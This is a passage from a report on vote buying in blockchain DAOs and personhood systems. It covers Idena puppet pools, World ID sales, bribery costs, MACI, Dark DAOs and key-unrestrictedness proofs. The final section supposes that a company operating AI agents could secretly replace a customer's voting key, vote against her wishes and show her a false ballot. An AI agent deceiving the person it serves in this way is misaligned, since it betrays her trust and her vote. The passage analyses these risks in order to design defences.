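Willing and exploited members leave the same records on a blockchain. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore count someone as a puppet only if another party has her key and she has no way to hold that party to account. Some puppets never had their keys, while others had them without understanding what they were for. Several observations suggest that the large pools fit this description:

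- The researchers found no advertisements for key-holding services, no lawsuits and no complaints from unpaid members. Operators, however, did complain that members had taken "their" money.
- The large pools with known locations were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, where members would have struggled to sue.
- The Russian operator and an Indonesian one, who together had about 14% of all accounts, said that they paid people to take the test.
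- An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, although that pool sometimes sent rewards back to its members.

There is strong evidence that operators had the keys but weaker evidence that members were puppets, because the operators' own statements cover only about 14 of the 40 percentage points. The rest depends partly on the lack of complaints, and cheated members who had never heard of Idena's forum would not have complained there. Asking members was also unreliable. One apparent user who requested improvements to the mobile app turned out to run more than 1,400 paid accounts.

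Some paid members may have fully understood the bargain. Whether they did matters for judging how operators treated them, but it makes little difference to a vote, because the operator can cast the ballot in both cases.

The 40% figure could be too low because Ohlhaver and colleagues did not examine another 84 pools with more than 15 accounts, which held 21.5% of the total. The number of entities could also be too low, since two independent operators might send each other money and be counted as one.

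### Sales of World IDs

People have also sold identities verified by iris scan. In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* reported that World's credentials were on sale for as little as $30. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* quotes a post that said buyers in China, where the app was unavailable, paid up to $30 for a registration that earned a $20 reward. If those prices are right, some buyers probably expected the token to gain value. According to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*, speculators allegedly persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their World IDs.

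Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data* described this as a trade in iris scans. The company replied that its main concern was verified World IDs sold through third-party apps, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. Sold IDs are the more direct threat to a voting system, because a buyer can immediately use one to pass as a verified person. The reports do not establish how many IDs were sold. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the problem continues and that the crypto investigator ZachXBT accuses World of having created a black market in verified accounts.

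World has proposed or introduced several countermeasures:

- **Reissue:** A seller could return to an Orb, get a new World ID and cancel the old one, so a buyer could never be sure of keeping it. Ohlhaver and colleagues found no sign that this was available by December 2023, though World had made it a priority for 2024.
- **Face checks:** The user's phone could compare her face with the one that enrolled. World's white paper concedes that a user's phone may not run the right program and that its camera input may be false.
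- **Continuity checks:** Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes a newer feature that checks whether the same person is present from one session to the next. Singal reports that World's October 2026 tools for banks include a check that a live person is present.

These measures make it harder to use an identity without its owner, but an owner can still show her face on request for a fee. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that stopping sales may encourage rentals, since puppeteering in Idena took hold after the network had discouraged account trading. The evidence comes from only one network, but the effect is plausible because a buyer risks the seller taking the identity back, while someone who pays by the session can stop paying.

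### Why a vote can be cheap

A person who cares only about money will rent out her vote when the payment exceeds what the vote is worth to her, which depends on her stake and the chance that her vote is decisive. In practice, she may also want compensation for the effort and the risk of being caught, and some people would refuse any payment.

Suppose a DAO has 10,001 members with one vote each and a treasury worth $100 per member, or about $1 million. A briber proposes that the DAO pay him the whole treasury.

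- Each member loses $100 if the proposal passes.
- A single vote matters most when everyone else is equally likely to vote either way. Even then, it decides the result only about 0.8% of the time, so it is worth 80 cents.
- The briber pays 6,000 members $1 each. He spends $6,000 and collects about $1 million.

The buyer needs only 5,001 votes, but buying more is safer. If he bought exactly 5,001 and everyone else voted no, every seller would be decisive and should hold out for $100. As it is, each seller ends up $99 poorer than if they had all refused.

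*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) describes an even cheaper offer. The briber pays one cent for every yes vote and promises each yes voter another $100 if the proposal passes by a single vote. Accepting leaves a member one cent better off whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, no single vote is decisive, so the briber pays only the one-cent bribes, $100 in total. However, the offer works only if the members believe that he would pay about $500,000 if exactly 5,001 of them voted yes.

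Spreading votes among more people makes bribery harder to organise but can make it cheaper. Austgen and colleagues point out that a briber can buy the same voting power for less from many small token holders than from a few large ones, because each small holder is less likely to decide the result.

Rented identities also weaken quadratic voting, even if every account belongs to a different verified person. In one of Austgen and colleagues' examples, a large holder has 256 tokens:

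- In one account, they give her √256 = 16 votes.
- She lends four tokens to each of 63 people and keeps four herself. The 64 accounts have two votes each, for a total of 128.
- She needs some way to make sure that the 63 people vote as she wants and return the tokens.

In quadratic funding, 100 rented identities can draw the same $9,900 subsidy as the developer's 100 forged names. Renting them at $14 each, the median reward in Idena, would cost $1,400 and leave a profit of $8,500.

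### Ballots that leave no receipt

A briber usually wants to check that the voter voted as agreed. In a receipt-free voting system, a voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to. She can take the money and vote as she likes, so the briber has less reason to pay. Most DAO votes are not receipt-free because anyone can look up how each wallet voted.

A briber can still pay for the result itself when the ballot is receipt-free. The table compares offers in the $1 million treasury example.

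| Offer | Cost to the briber | Must he check individual votes? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to each of 6,000 members for a yes vote | $6,000 | Yes |
| One cent for each yes vote, plus $100 if the vote is decisive | $100 if everyone accepts | Yes |
| $100.01 to each of 5,001 chosen members if the proposal passes | About $500,000 | No |
| $100.01 to every member if the proposal passes | About $1 million, slightly more than the treasury | No |

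Without receipts proving how members voted, a vote buyer has to cover their full losses instead of the tiny value of a single vote. That makes the attack far more expensive, but the buyer could still pay a bare majority to rob everyone else.

A polling booth keeps a briber from watching someone vote, but people voting at home don't have one. One approach is to give each voter fake credentials as well as a real one. Ford describes a system called TRIP, in which a voter visits a private booth once and prints both kinds on paper. She knows which is real from the order in which the machine prints them, but she cannot prove it to anyone later. All the credentials seem to work when she votes online, but only votes cast with the real one count, so she can sell a fake and still cast her own vote.

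In a user study that Ford reports, 96% of participants understood fake credentials and 76% created at least one, but only 53% said they would do so in reality. If 53% of sellers handed over a fake, a briber who paid $10 per credential would get 47 real votes for $1,000, or about $21 each. That would roughly double his cost per vote but wouldn't stop him. The share of fakes could be higher among sellers, since people who plan to cheat a briber have more reason than most to print one.

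### How a bribed voter can change her vote under MACI

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Buterin proposed in 2019, aims for a similar result without a booth. Voters send encrypted ballots to a blockchain, and a coordinator can decrypt them. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) explains how a voter can also replace her key in secret. Suppose Pia opposes a proposal and a briber offers her $20 to support it.

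1. Pia registers with key A.
2. She sends an encrypted message that replaces key A with key B.
3. With the briber watching, she signs a yes vote with key A, encrypts it and sends it. He sees it arrive on the blockchain and pays her.
4. She later sends a no vote signed with key B.
5. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts everything, rejects the yes vote because key A is no longer valid, and counts the no vote.

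The coordinator publishes the result with two zero-knowledge proofs. One shows that the list of votes to be counted contains only valid messages, and the other shows that the tally follows from that list. A smart contract checks both proofs, so anyone can trust the tally, but the briber cannot learn that Pia's yes vote was not counted.

The proofs do not stop the coordinator from revealing how people voted. A coordinator who works with the briber can tell him that Pia changed her key, and the bribe becomes enforceable again. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* calls this reliance on a central authority MACI's one major flaw. If several parties shared the coordinator's job, the briber would have to corrupt more people, but the version of MACI in use at the time did not allow this.

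MACI also depends on voters controlling their own keys. If Pia gives key A to the briber, either of them can replace it, and whoever does so first controls her vote. Buterin's original design discourages sharing keys with a deposit that anyone with the key can take. Idena's locked earnings worked similarly, and operators responded by paying people to take the test. An operator who creates a member's key, as some in Idena did, can replace it at any time, and the member cannot secretly change her vote because she has never seen the key.

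### Dark DAOs

A briber can also get around MACI without learning the voter's key. A "Dark DAO", a term from a 2018 blog post by Daian and colleagues, is an automated pool for buying votes in secret. Austgen and colleagues broaden the term to cover pools that misuse any system of credentials. They list three features:

- Nobody looking at the blockchain can tell members from other voters.
- A member gets paid if and only if the buyer gets the vote.
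- The buyer gains control of that vote and nothing else, so the member's money stays safe.

Such a pool relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer chip that runs a program and keeps its data hidden even from the computer's owner. The chip can create the voter's key and let her use it for everything except the vote she has sold. It can also prove to the buyer that it is running the program that enforces this restriction.

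This defeats MACI because Pia could no longer replace her key in secret. The program would not sign the message, and she could not sign it elsewhere because she would never have seen the key. *Liquefaction* (2024) concludes that Dark DAOs break both MACI and Civitas, an earlier voting system based on fake credentials. People can also take part in a Dark DAO secretly, so even a rumour of one could make people doubt a result.

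Austgen and colleagues built a working Dark DAO prototype in 2023, and joining it cost a voter less than a cent in fees. They did not consider Dark DAOs a threat at the time, because a few large holders decided most DAO votes and a briber could approach them directly. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) reports that nobody had used a Dark DAO in a real vote, and describes effective countermeasures as an open problem. But an automated market for votes would be most useful to a briber in a DAO that gives one vote to each verified person, because power there is spread among many small voters.

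### Proving that a key is unrestricted

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes that voters prove they can use their keys without restriction. The proof shows that the voter was able to see the whole key, so she could have copied it and used the copy to break any promise to a briber. An ordinary proof that somebody has a key does not show this, because a voter and her sealed chip can produce one together.

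They built two versions:

- In the first, a sealed chip runs a program that reveals the key to the voter on request, and the chip certifies that it is running this program. This version assumes that nobody can run one sealed environment inside another.
- In the second, the voter must use her key to solve a puzzle within a time limit. Only a chip made for cryptocurrency mining is fast enough. Such chips accept only unencrypted data, so she can read the key on its way to the chip.

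If MACI required this proof, a Dark DAO could no longer guarantee Pia's vote, because she might have secretly replaced her key. The proof is less effective for systems with fake credentials. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that a briber could still learn from a sealed chip which credential is real.

The proof also doesn't show that the voter is the only person with the key, or that whoever has it is the right person. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that this leaves Idena's problem unsolved. A pool operator who has 500 people's full keys could pass the test 500 times. If restricted keys became useless for selling votes, paying people for full access to their accounts might become more attractive.

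In a 2023 essay, Buterin suggested countering vote selling with multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate something together without revealing their data to one another. But he doubted that any method could rule out coercion, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik says Worldcoin’s Iris Scanning ‘Sufficient’ in Privacy Preservation*. He thought a realistic goal was to make such abuse more annoying to carry out and easier to detect.

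### When an AI agent holds the key

No published experiment seems to have tested whether secret voting becomes easier or harder when a voter gives their voting key to an AI agent. The designs suggest that it depends on who controls the computer the agent runs on.

If the agent runs on Pia's own device, it could make MACI easier to use. A person has to remember to replace her key before the briber arrives, keep the new one hidden and then lie convincingly. Software could replace the key immediately after registration and routinely send a few invalid votes. Nearly half the participants in Ford's study did not expect to create a fake credential themselves, and an agent could take such precautions for them.

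Secrecy is harder to protect when a company runs the agent. Pia can lie to a briber about how she voted, but the agent may keep a log. The briber would have no reason to trust a log that Pia could edit, so it could serve as a receipt only if the company signed it. A sealed chip could provide similar proof by certifying the instructions the agent followed.

The usual safeguards for agents may also conflict with secret voting. *Toward Web 4.0* describes permissions that expire or limit spending, and new standards that support keys created inside sealed chips. These protect Pia from an agent that tries to empty her wallet. But a chip that restricts what an agent can sign can also restrict what Pia can sign, which is how a Dark DAO works. A poll that required proof of an unrestricted key would have to reject honest principals whose agents use such chips, unless those principals could also get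 the full key.

A company that holds the keys of 10,000 customers is in much the same position as an Idena pool operator. It could sell all their votes at once, and an encrypted ballot would help conceal the sale. In a public vote, Pia could look up how her agent had voted. Under MACI, the company could secretly replace her key, vote "yes", and then show her an encrypted "no" vote.

The simplest protection is for Pia to keep the voting key on her own device. Her agent could read the proposals and draft a ballot for her to sign. That takes some of the time Event Horizon's agents were meant to save. Another option is to give the agent a limited key that can vote but can't replace Pia's main key, so that she can secretly overrule the agent. MACI would need a new feature to support this, because it treats whoever has the current key as the voter.
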